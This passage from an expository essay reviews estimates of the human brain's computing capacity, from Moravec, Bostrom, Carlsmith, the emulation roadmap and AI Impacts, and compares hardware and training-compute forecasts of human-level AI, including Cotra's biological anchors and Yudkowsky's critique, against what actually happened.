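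Moravec's figure depends on someone writing a program for thinking that is as efficient as those for finding edges. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, since a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that time. He meant the figure for programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom accepted that nobody in 1998 understood the cortex well enough to write such programs. He added that if researchers had to build a whole brain before they could simplify its modules, the reduction in computing would come only after human-level AI existed.

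Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction independently, so Moravec could have made the same argument if Deep Blue had needed only a thousandth of the brain figure. The match would have contradicted his estimate only if Deep Blue had needed more computing power than he attributed to the whole brain.

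Carlsmith made a similar comparison with the cortex, using EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. In his middle case, he assumed that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01–0.1% of the brain. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His other assumptions gave results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls his inputs "very made-up". AI Impacts reports that the AI theorist Eric Drexler made several comparisons between AI systems and brain functions and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s.

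Such comparisons are most useful for challenging very high estimates. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg (2016) examined a claim about the energy needs of a brain-like computer that implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, or 10^22 with slightly more efficient chips. He objected that a graphics chip of around 10^11 FLOP/s could already transcribe speech fairly well. Speech recognition uses only a small part of the brain, but surely more than the one part in a hundred billion that the higher figure would imply.

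### Counting synapses

The most common method needs no theory of what any part of the brain is for. Neurons communicate by short electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The estimator multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one carries a signal and by how much computing each signal represents. Bostrom's version was

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17,

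which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. Counting each bit as one operation is only a convention. He presented the result as an upper bound, and explained the thousandfold gap between it and Moravec's figure by redundancy, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be heard above the noise.

A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the average neuron fires far less often than 100 times a second. Carlsmith considers 0.1 to 1 times a second most plausible, and AI Impacts uses 0.1 to 2. With only the firing rate changed to Carlsmith's range, Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15. The lower end is within a factor of three of Moravec's estimate, before any allowance for redundancy.

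These quiet neurons reduce the computing needed only if the program skips inactive synapses. Many simulations advance in small time steps and update every synapse at each step, whether or not a signal has arrived. Bostrom noted that his 100 signals per second corresponded to steps of 10 milliseconds, and that steps of 1 millisecond would multiply the total by ten. He kept his estimate because his other inputs seemed too high. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an event-driven alternative that updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and estimates that this reduces the computing by about a factor of a hundred. The saving shrinks in dense, busy networks, where keeping track of all the events takes a lot of computing.

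The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same method in 1999. As Sandberg and Bostrom later summarised it, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used about 10^16 for a machine that does what the brain does, and about 10^19 for one that simulates individual neurons and their connections. The second figure is a thousand times higher because real connections respond to their inputs in complicated ways.

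J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute in 2009, also arrived at 10^16. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10,000 connections and 100 firings per second to get 10^17, then divided by ten because these were all maximum values and the brain never runs at full capacity. The agreement between Bostrom, Kurzweil and Hall is weak evidence that they are right, since they did nearly the same calculation with similarly high rates. Hall also assigned 10^11, the speed of a good desktop computer, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who like McCarthy insisted that existing machines were fast enough.

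### How much detail an emulation needs

An emulation has to match a brain's inner workings, so its designers can't replace a thousand neurons with a shortcut just because it produces good answers. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists eleven levels of detail at which one might attempt emulation. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the number of things to track, the operations each needs per time step, and the number of steps per second. They gave no total for the two coarsest levels or the quantum level.

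| Level of detail | Items to track | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Individual spikes and synapses | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^16 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
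| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30, which omits the single-molecule level. With that level included, the range covers 28 powers of ten instead of 15. They also repeat the roadmap's highest storage figure, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is an arithmetic error. Storing 14 bytes for each of 10,000 compartments in 10^11 neurons takes 1.12 × 10^17 bits.

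The speed estimates also contain errors. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 operations per step for each synapse in the spiking model, so the total should be 10^19, ten times the figure they give. In an appendix, they estimate that a detailed electrical model needs 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, based on 1,200 operations per compartment per second. Their source gives 1,200 operations per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think precision mattered much, because a tenfold increase in complexity would add only about five years to a forecast.

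The choice of level affects the estimate far more. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that below some scale, details stop affecting what the brain does. Engineers can predict a computer's logic without following individual electrons, but nobody can predict turbulence in a fluid from its large-scale motion alone. They concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants put the cut-off somewhere between individual spikes and concentrations of small molecules. Even within this fairly narrow consensus, estimates run from 10^18 to 10^25, a factor of ten million.

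Better mathematics could also change these figures. The roadmap cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of single-neuron models. The standard Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, take about 1,200 operations per millisecond and reproduce 19 features of real neurons' behaviour. Izhikevich's simplified model reproduces 21 features with 13 operations per millisecond. It imitates a neuron's firing pattern without representing the physics that causes it, so it helps only if the brain's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on that physics.

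Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the hardware requirement "radically uncertain". They calculated how much 16-bit arithmetic two fairly simple models of a human brain would need. One treats each neuron as a single point, and the other divides it into five compartments. Both models are within reach of a cluster like xAI's Colossus, but neither can form new long-term memories. A highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

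### Communication

All of these figures count arithmetic, and a brain may be limited by how quickly it moves information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore uses TEPS (traversed edges per second), the unit of the Graph500 ranking, which times a search through a very large random network. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, or edges, so each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

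1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

IBM's Sequoia, the Graph500 leader in November 2014, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is above the bottom of the estimated range for the brain and about a thirtieth of the top.

AI Impacts had good reasons to prefer this unit. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, and counting them is easier than deciding what qualifies as an operation inside a cell. AI Impacts also estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy for communication, which suggests that communication is important to how the brain works.

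The comparison still requires several assumptions. AI Impacts ignores traffic inside neurons and treats following a link as equal to sending a spike, although the exact timing of a spike might carry extra information. It also assumes that the average synapse is as active as the average neuron, which would be wrong if busy neurons have unusually many or few synapses. Each point in the benchmark's network has about 32 links, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

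Like Bostrom's estimate, AI Impacts' TEPS figure multiplies synapses by firing rate, but it uses a lower rate and leaves out the 5 bits. This makes it less independent of estimates of computation than AI Impacts suggests when it calls the figure a "relatively independent" complement to them. The new part is the measure of computer performance.

Converting the brain's TEPS estimate into FLOP/s makes it less reliable, because the ratio between the two units depends on the design of the machines used to calculate it. AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers, found between one and two billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and used this ratio to place the brain at 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The top LINPACK score has since grown faster than the top score on Graph500's main test, so a ratio based on newer machines would produce a higher FLOP/s estimate for the brain.

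Memory capacity has also fallen behind processing speed. Bostrom left memory out of his analysis because computers had always had roughly one byte for each operation per second, and he expected a brain simulation to need less than that. Moravec's estimates for the brain have the same ratio, with 100 million megabytes of memory (one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses) and 100 million MIPS of processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, which had 41 teraflops and 10 terabytes of memory, with El Capitan, which has 1.74 exaflops and 5.4 petabytes. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times the memory, or about 0.003 bytes for each operation per second. The roadmap's spiking model needs 10^18 FLOP/s and 8 petabytes, so El Capitan is nominally fast enough to run it but has too little memory to hold it.

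### Carlsmith's synthesis

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to combine the methods. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked what speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task a brain can. This is a looser requirement than emulation, because the machine doesn't have to work the way the brain does.

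Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, a more careful version of the synapse count. He adds up the computing needed for ordinary signalling between neurons, for learning, and for everything else, such as slower chemical signals. For ordinary signalling:

- 10^14–10^15 synapses × 0.1–1 spikes per second = 10^13–10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, that makes 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s.
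- 10^11 neurons × 100–1,000,000 FLOP/s each, to work out when each one fires, also makes 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike adds a fixed amount to the next cell's input. Allowing up to 100 FLOPs per spike leaves room for complications. A budget of a million FLOP/s per neuron is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of the whole cell, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more than necessary.

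He then argues that learning and the other signalling mechanisms fit within the same range. Many learning processes are slow, so a program could update them less often. The other mechanisms are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or less clearly connected to performance. He admits that learning is a major source of uncertainty. This part of the argument would fail if a faithful model of one synapse's learning needed thousands of operations per spike.

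The other three methods serve mainly as checks on this range. The functional method covers the comparisons with the retina and visual cortex. The communication method includes the TEPS estimate and a rough calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which suggests that the brain moves information no better than a single Nvidia V100 chip. If computing capacity scales with communication capacity, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith did not vet either calculation.

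Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to bound its computing capacity. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erased a single bit, an ideal computer on the same power could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit operations, and to about 10^19 for operations that erase as many bits as those in present multiplying circuits. These figures don't strictly limit the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not be doing anything like a FLOP, and a machine can in theory perform long computations while erasing very few bits. Still, several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is well below the limit.

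Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. A neural network that other researchers trained to copy a single neuron in detail could imply about 10^21 for the whole brain. But lower figures may suffice because neurons are noisy and redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, though he warns that his choice of experts may have favoured people sympathetic to them. He is a philosopher by training, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

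### Newer figures

Some later writers start from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts it unchanged as a benchmark for the human mind. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, raises it by "around 1-2" powers of ten on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. The model's final value of 10^24 FLOP per year is about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. This adjustment is debatable because the brain's low energy use doesn't show that it needs few operations, and Carlsmith lists the constraints on the brain's evolution as a reason to expect that engineers could do better.

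*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates. One method yields 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s and the other yields 6.24 × 10^18, although the paper calls them equivalent. The lower estimate assumes that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, which is their physical maximum. At a realistic average of one firing per second, the same multiplication would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s, close to Moravec's and Carlsmith's estimates.

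*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16, give or take a factor of ten, as a reference unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. It notes that estimates usually range from 10^15 to 10^17 and attributes this spread to the lack of a standard definition of an operation in the brain. Newer work has not narrowed the range much. Most estimates for matching the brain's performance still fall between 10^14 and 10^17, while estimates for emulating it start near the top of that range.

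### When the fastest machine passed each estimate

The table compares the main estimates with the LINPACK record in past TOP500 lists. For each estimate, it gives the year of the first list whose leading machine exceeded that estimate.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Year passed | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up (Moravec) | 10^14 | 2005 | Blue Gene/L |
| Synapse count at 0.1–1 Hz (Bostrom's other inputs) | 2.5 × 10^14 – 2.5 × 10^15 | 2005–2010 | Blue Gene/L, Tianhe-1A |
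| Probably sufficient (Carlsmith) | 10^15 | 2008 | Roadrunner |
| Functional equivalence (Kurzweil) | 10^16 | 2011 | K Computer |
| TEPS converted to FLOP/s (AI Impacts) | 0.9 × 10^16 – 3.4 × 10^17 | 2011–2020 | K Computer, Fugaku |
| Synapse count at 100 Hz (Bostrom) | 10^17 | 2018 | Summit |
| Spiking emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 | 2022 | Frontier |
| Neuron-level simulation (Kurzweil) | 10^19 | Not yet | |
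| Unlikely to need more (Carlsmith) | 10^21 | Not yet | |
| Electrical emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^22 | Not yet | |
| Single-molecule emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^43 | Not yet | |

These years depend on LINPACK's 64-bit arithmetic. A program that imitates noisy neurons can probably use shorter numbers, and the 200,000 chips of Colossus have a theoretical 16-bit speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 20 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^19. A program that spends its time fetching data would run much more slowly. On the HPCG benchmark, even LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of Bostrom's 10^17.

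Because supercomputer speed grows exponentially, even a large error in R shifts the forecast date by relatively few years. If R is a thousand times larger, speed must double about ten more times (2^10 = 1,024), which takes about ten and a half years at the pace of 1993 to 2013. This is why Moravec and Bostrom could disagree a thousandfold about the brain's computing capacity and still expect the hardware within a couple of decades of each other. The record speed passed 10^14 in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, thirteen years apart.

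Since growth slowed, an error in the estimate shifts the forecast date twice as far as it did before. With a doubling time of 2.2 years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 22 years. For emulation, the workshop participants' favoured range of 10^18 to 10^25 now spans about 51 years.

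## Turning speed trends into dates, and how the forecasts fared

The forecast date is the present date plus the doubling time × log₂(required speed ÷ present speed). When Bostrom made his forecast in December 1997, Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations per second, was 6.06 doublings above the record supercomputer speed, and Bostrom's own upper bound, 10^17, was 16.02 doublings above it. Bostrom tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

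| Required speed | 12-month doubling | 18-month doubling | Dates in Bostrom's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's printed dates are up to two years later than the formula gives, and he doesn't explain why. The choice of doubling time affects the dates more, since lengthening it by six months delays the lower forecast by three years and the upper one by eight. With the two-year doubling time that Moore predicted in 1975, the upper forecast would have been 2030.

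The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, which is hard to justify once a forecast runs past human-level AI. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match a brain in 2023 and to have ten billion times a brain's power by 2049. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would speed up chip research and break the trend. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep the trend going. That is possible, but he gave no reason why the extra research would offset the growing difficulty of making better chips by just enough to keep the doubling time constant.

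### Three clocks

Bostrom's dates are for the fastest supercomputer, which AI researchers might not be able to match for another ten years. Moravec's are for a $1,000 machine that could undercut human workers. A hardware forecast can therefore be based on the fastest machine, the machine an AI laboratory can get, or a machine cheap enough to compete with a worker.

These clocks can be decades apart. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, noted that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations per second, though roboticists couldn't use them. Virginia Tech had built a machine of that speed from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, a record low price. Meanwhile Seegrid, which Moravec had co-founded, was building self-driving vehicles with computers that did about a billion operations per second, which he rated as the brainpower of a guppy. These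 computers were about ten thousand times slower than the Virginia Tech machine, a gap of 13 doublings, or 13 to 20 years at Bostrom's rates.

Moravec changed the basis of his forecasts as his hopes for funding faded. In 1974 he estimated the brain's speed at 10^12 operations per second. He thought an Apollo-scale effort could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he hoped only for the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories, which he thought could produce a suitable supercomputer in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to forecast from falling prices instead.

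In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised the requirement to 10^13. He projected that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. (In 2004 he remembered the cheaper machine as costing $10,000.)

Ten years later, Moravec raised the requirement again to 10^14, because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The date for a $1,000 machine hardly changed, since the price of computing had been falling faster than before. A personal computer of 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the requirement. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, which would take until 2017 at the 12-month pace of the late 1990s and until 2027 at the 18-month pace of the 1980s. Moravec himself forecast the 2020s.

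Kurzweil also based his forecasts on the price of computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by about 2020. In 2015, AI Impacts priced brain-equivalent hardware by the hour, as an employer would price labor. It estimated that hardware with the brain's communication capacity would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and expected the price to fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

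### The hardware record

The forecasts for the fastest machines did well. Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, so the record had doubled about every 12.6 months since Bostrom wrote, very close to his faster assumption. The record passed 10^17 in 2018, for an average doubling time of about 15 months over the whole period, midway between his two assumptions. It crossed both thresholds within the ranges he forecast. He was somewhat lucky with the upper threshold, because he had doubted that Moore's law could support forecasts beyond about 2012, and growth did slow soon after that.

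Price forecasts are harder to check because the result depends on the number format. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 graphics card from 2017, has a theoretical speed of 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second. It met Moravec's 1988 target for a $1,000 computer about thirteen years early, leaving aside the cost of the rest of the computer. Nvidia's RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, reaches 56 trillion at 32 bits and more than 100 trillion at 16 bits. His 1998 forecast therefore came true in the decade he named, provided that a brain-like program can work with 16-bit numbers.

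Moravec's targets were reached when they were because of graphics chips, which few people had anticipated. J. Storrs Hall of the Foresight Institute had expected $1,000 machines to reach Moravec's level in about 2020. In 2009 he was surprised to find that a $500 graphics card already delivered a couple of teraflops. His target was 3 × 10^13 operations per second, which is between Moravec's two estimates. A hobbyist could have reached it with about sixteen of these cards, for $8,000.

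Kurzweil's price forecast was much too early. At 16 bits, the RTX 5080 reaches at most one-fortieth of the 10^16 operations per second he forecast. Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10^15 for the card, but that figure uses 4-bit numbers and relies on skipping zeros, and it is still less than a fifth of his. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits in about 2040.

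Computing at the brain's estimated speed looks cheaper when the hardware is rented. In 2025, cloud companies charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, which has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Renting enough computing power to match Carlsmith's estimate for the brain therefore cost less per hour than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Matching Kurzweil's 10^16 cost $20 to $30 an hour, and matching Bostrom's 10^17 cost $200 to $300.

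Computing at the speeds in AI Impacts' range, converted to FLOP/s, cost between about $20 and $1,000 an hour, so only the lower part of the range had fallen below $100. However, the conversion was based on supercomputers' 64-bit speeds. At an H100's 64-bit speed of 36 to 43 teraflops on LINPACK, the same work would cost 23 to 28 times as much.

| Forecast | Clock | Speed | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
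| Moravec, 1988 | $10 million supercomputer | 10^13 | Before 2010 | By 2004, for $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | $1,000 computer | 10^13 | By 2030 | By 2017 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Record machine | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Record machine | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer | 10^14 | 2020s | By 2025, at 16 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 computer | 10^16 | About 2020 | Not yet |
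| AI Impacts, 2015 | $100 an hour | 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | 2022–2029 | Lower part of range only, at 16 bits |

### The AI claims

No human-level AI existed when the supercomputer speed record passed 10^14 in 2005 or when it passed 10^17 in 2018. Bostrom allowed AI laboratories ten extra years, which extends his lower case to 2015 and his upper case to 2028. Human-level AI did not exist by 2015 either, so his lower case failed.

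Bostrom's forecast failed because he was wrong about the software. He had guessed that neuroscientists would know the brain's basic principles by about 2012, and they didn't. He also thought that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train models with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections. Bostrom was right about the hardware and right that machines would learn from examples, but he expected the learning method to come from neuroscience.

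People often misreport Moravec's AI forecasts by treating his hardware dates as dates for AI. One section of *Mind Children* is titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. A decade later he was more cautious. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected robots with computers of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after he expected such computers to be cheap. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he called his time scale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

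Kurzweil has predicted human-level machines for 2029 since before his 2005 book, and he kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). If such machines do arrive by then, they will arrive without the cheap hardware he expected to come first.

Some other forecast dates have passed. In 1993 Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023, though in the same speech he gave a wider window of 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself to superhuman level.

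Moravec based his dates on the price of computing because he thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person. That reasoning also failed. In 2020 Microsoft built a machine with 10,000 graphics chips for OpenAI, with a theoretical speed above 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and xAI later spent an estimated $7 billion on Colossus. The companies could justify spending this much because they could train a model once and then run millions of copies. Moravec had described this arrangement himself in 1998, when he wrote that large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from huge collections of examples and that manufacturers would copy the results into each robot. But he based his dates on the cost of the robot's computer and made no separate estimate for the factory computers.

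### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) on the cost of training. She estimated when an AI project could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She therefore expressed the computing requirement as a total number of operations instead of a speed.

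Nobody knew how much training such a model would take. Cotra used the brain as an example of a general intelligence that some process had already produced, and asked how much computation that process had used. Evolution and a human childhood both count as training in some sense, but they differ enormously in length. She settled on six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability. Epoch AI lists their median values in a visual summary of the report:

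| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, with tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
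| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six figures are far too low.

The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, Cotra started with a model that does about as much computing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For a language model that is three or four words. The training cost is then

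FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of training examples.

The horizon length is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for predicting the next word but might take months for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. She based the number of examples on measurements of how much data neural networks need as they grow.

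The lifetime anchor depends heavily on an upward adjustment. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs only about 10^24 operations in 32 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 to train, so without the adjustment, human-level AI would have needed only about ten times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra raised the figure to 10^28, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents. That is a reasonable argument for some increase, but not for a ten-thousandfold increase in particular.

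Cotra combined three trends to estimate when a project could pay for the training. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest national economy. Her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. When she published the draft, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

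### The revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050, and her median moved to about 2040.

Most of Cotra's reasons for revising her forecast had little to do with the brain. She had originally pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, including most scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating AI research alone would be enough, because the resulting systems could then work out how to automate the rest. She expected training on short tasks to be sufficient for this, since programmers get quick feedback on their code. She also found that her starting figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. Correcting it moved the forecast by only about two years, because she expected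 the size of affordable training runs to grow so quickly.

Others also got earlier dates by changing the inputs. Marius Hobbhahn reran the model for *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and judged 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. In 2023, Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development, which brought the median forward to 2043. Cotra later estimated a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, but for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI.

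In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander used a comparison by John Crox to work out where the report had gone wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computing, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but data up to 2025 put the factor at 10.7. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices, but they had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the later data put the rate at 200%. That error accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model and got a forecast of 2030.

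The date the formula gives depends heavily on the growth rate. Training compute must double 38 times to get from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it doubles every 6.5 months and reaches the anchor in 2041. A factor of 10.7 a year shortens the doubling time to 3.5 months and moves the date to 2031. Cotra's median was later than both dates, mainly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

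Alexander concludes that the choice of anchor barely mattered because the highest and lowest ones cancelled out. This holds for the weighted average, but the long-horizon anchor is 100,000 times as large as the short-horizon one, a difference of nine years at the slower growth rate and five at the faster one. A forecaster who used only one anchor could have made as large an error as Cotra did on algorithms.

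### Yudkowsky's critique

In a 2021 essay written as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing, but they have no graph of the other two, and lacking either one is enough to make a predicted date unreliable.

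This is a more precise version of McCarthy's old objection. Moravec recalled McCarthy joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The economist Robin Hanson also raised the point in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He wrote that if knowledge limits a field of AI, there is no particular reason to expect its abilities to follow computing power.

Yudkowsky argues that there is no special reason to treat the brain's computing speed as the threshold for human-level AI, and he applies the same reasoning to energy to show why. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they know less about computation.

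He is confident that a well-designed mind could manage with less computing than a brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always speed up a task whose steps depend on each other. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum of energy for its computation, and that the machinery for general intelligence evolved recently and is unlikely to be well optimised.

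This is why Yudkowsky criticized Cotra's median. Knowledge about AI accumulates and rarely disappears, so a calculation based on the best methods of 2020 should tend to overestimate the computation needed. He had reacted the same way in about 2006 to an estimate that human-level AI would take 10^43 operations because evolution had used that many. He was sure that a method needing less computation would replace an imitation of evolution, though he didn't know which. He thought the same would happen to Cotra's training method if developers had thirty years to improve on it.

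He also doubts that algorithmic progress reduces the computing a task needs at a steady rate. By his reading, Cotra's rate implies that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading professionals. Defenders answered that the rate is an average over many tasks, some of which improved much faster. That is a fair defence, but if rates vary that much, the average is a poor guide to any particular task, including the one Cotra was forecasting.

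Finally, he suspects that forecasters adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable. The writer Charles Platt observed that people always put strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report, with a median of 2050, fits that pattern, as does Vinge's headline figure. But Moravec's 1999 forecast was 51 years ahead, Kurzweil has kept to a date that was 24 years ahead in 2005 and five in 2024, and Cotra's median was only 18 years ahead by 2022. Even where the pattern holds, it is a reason to examine a forecaster's assumptions, not evidence that they are wrong.

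### The replies

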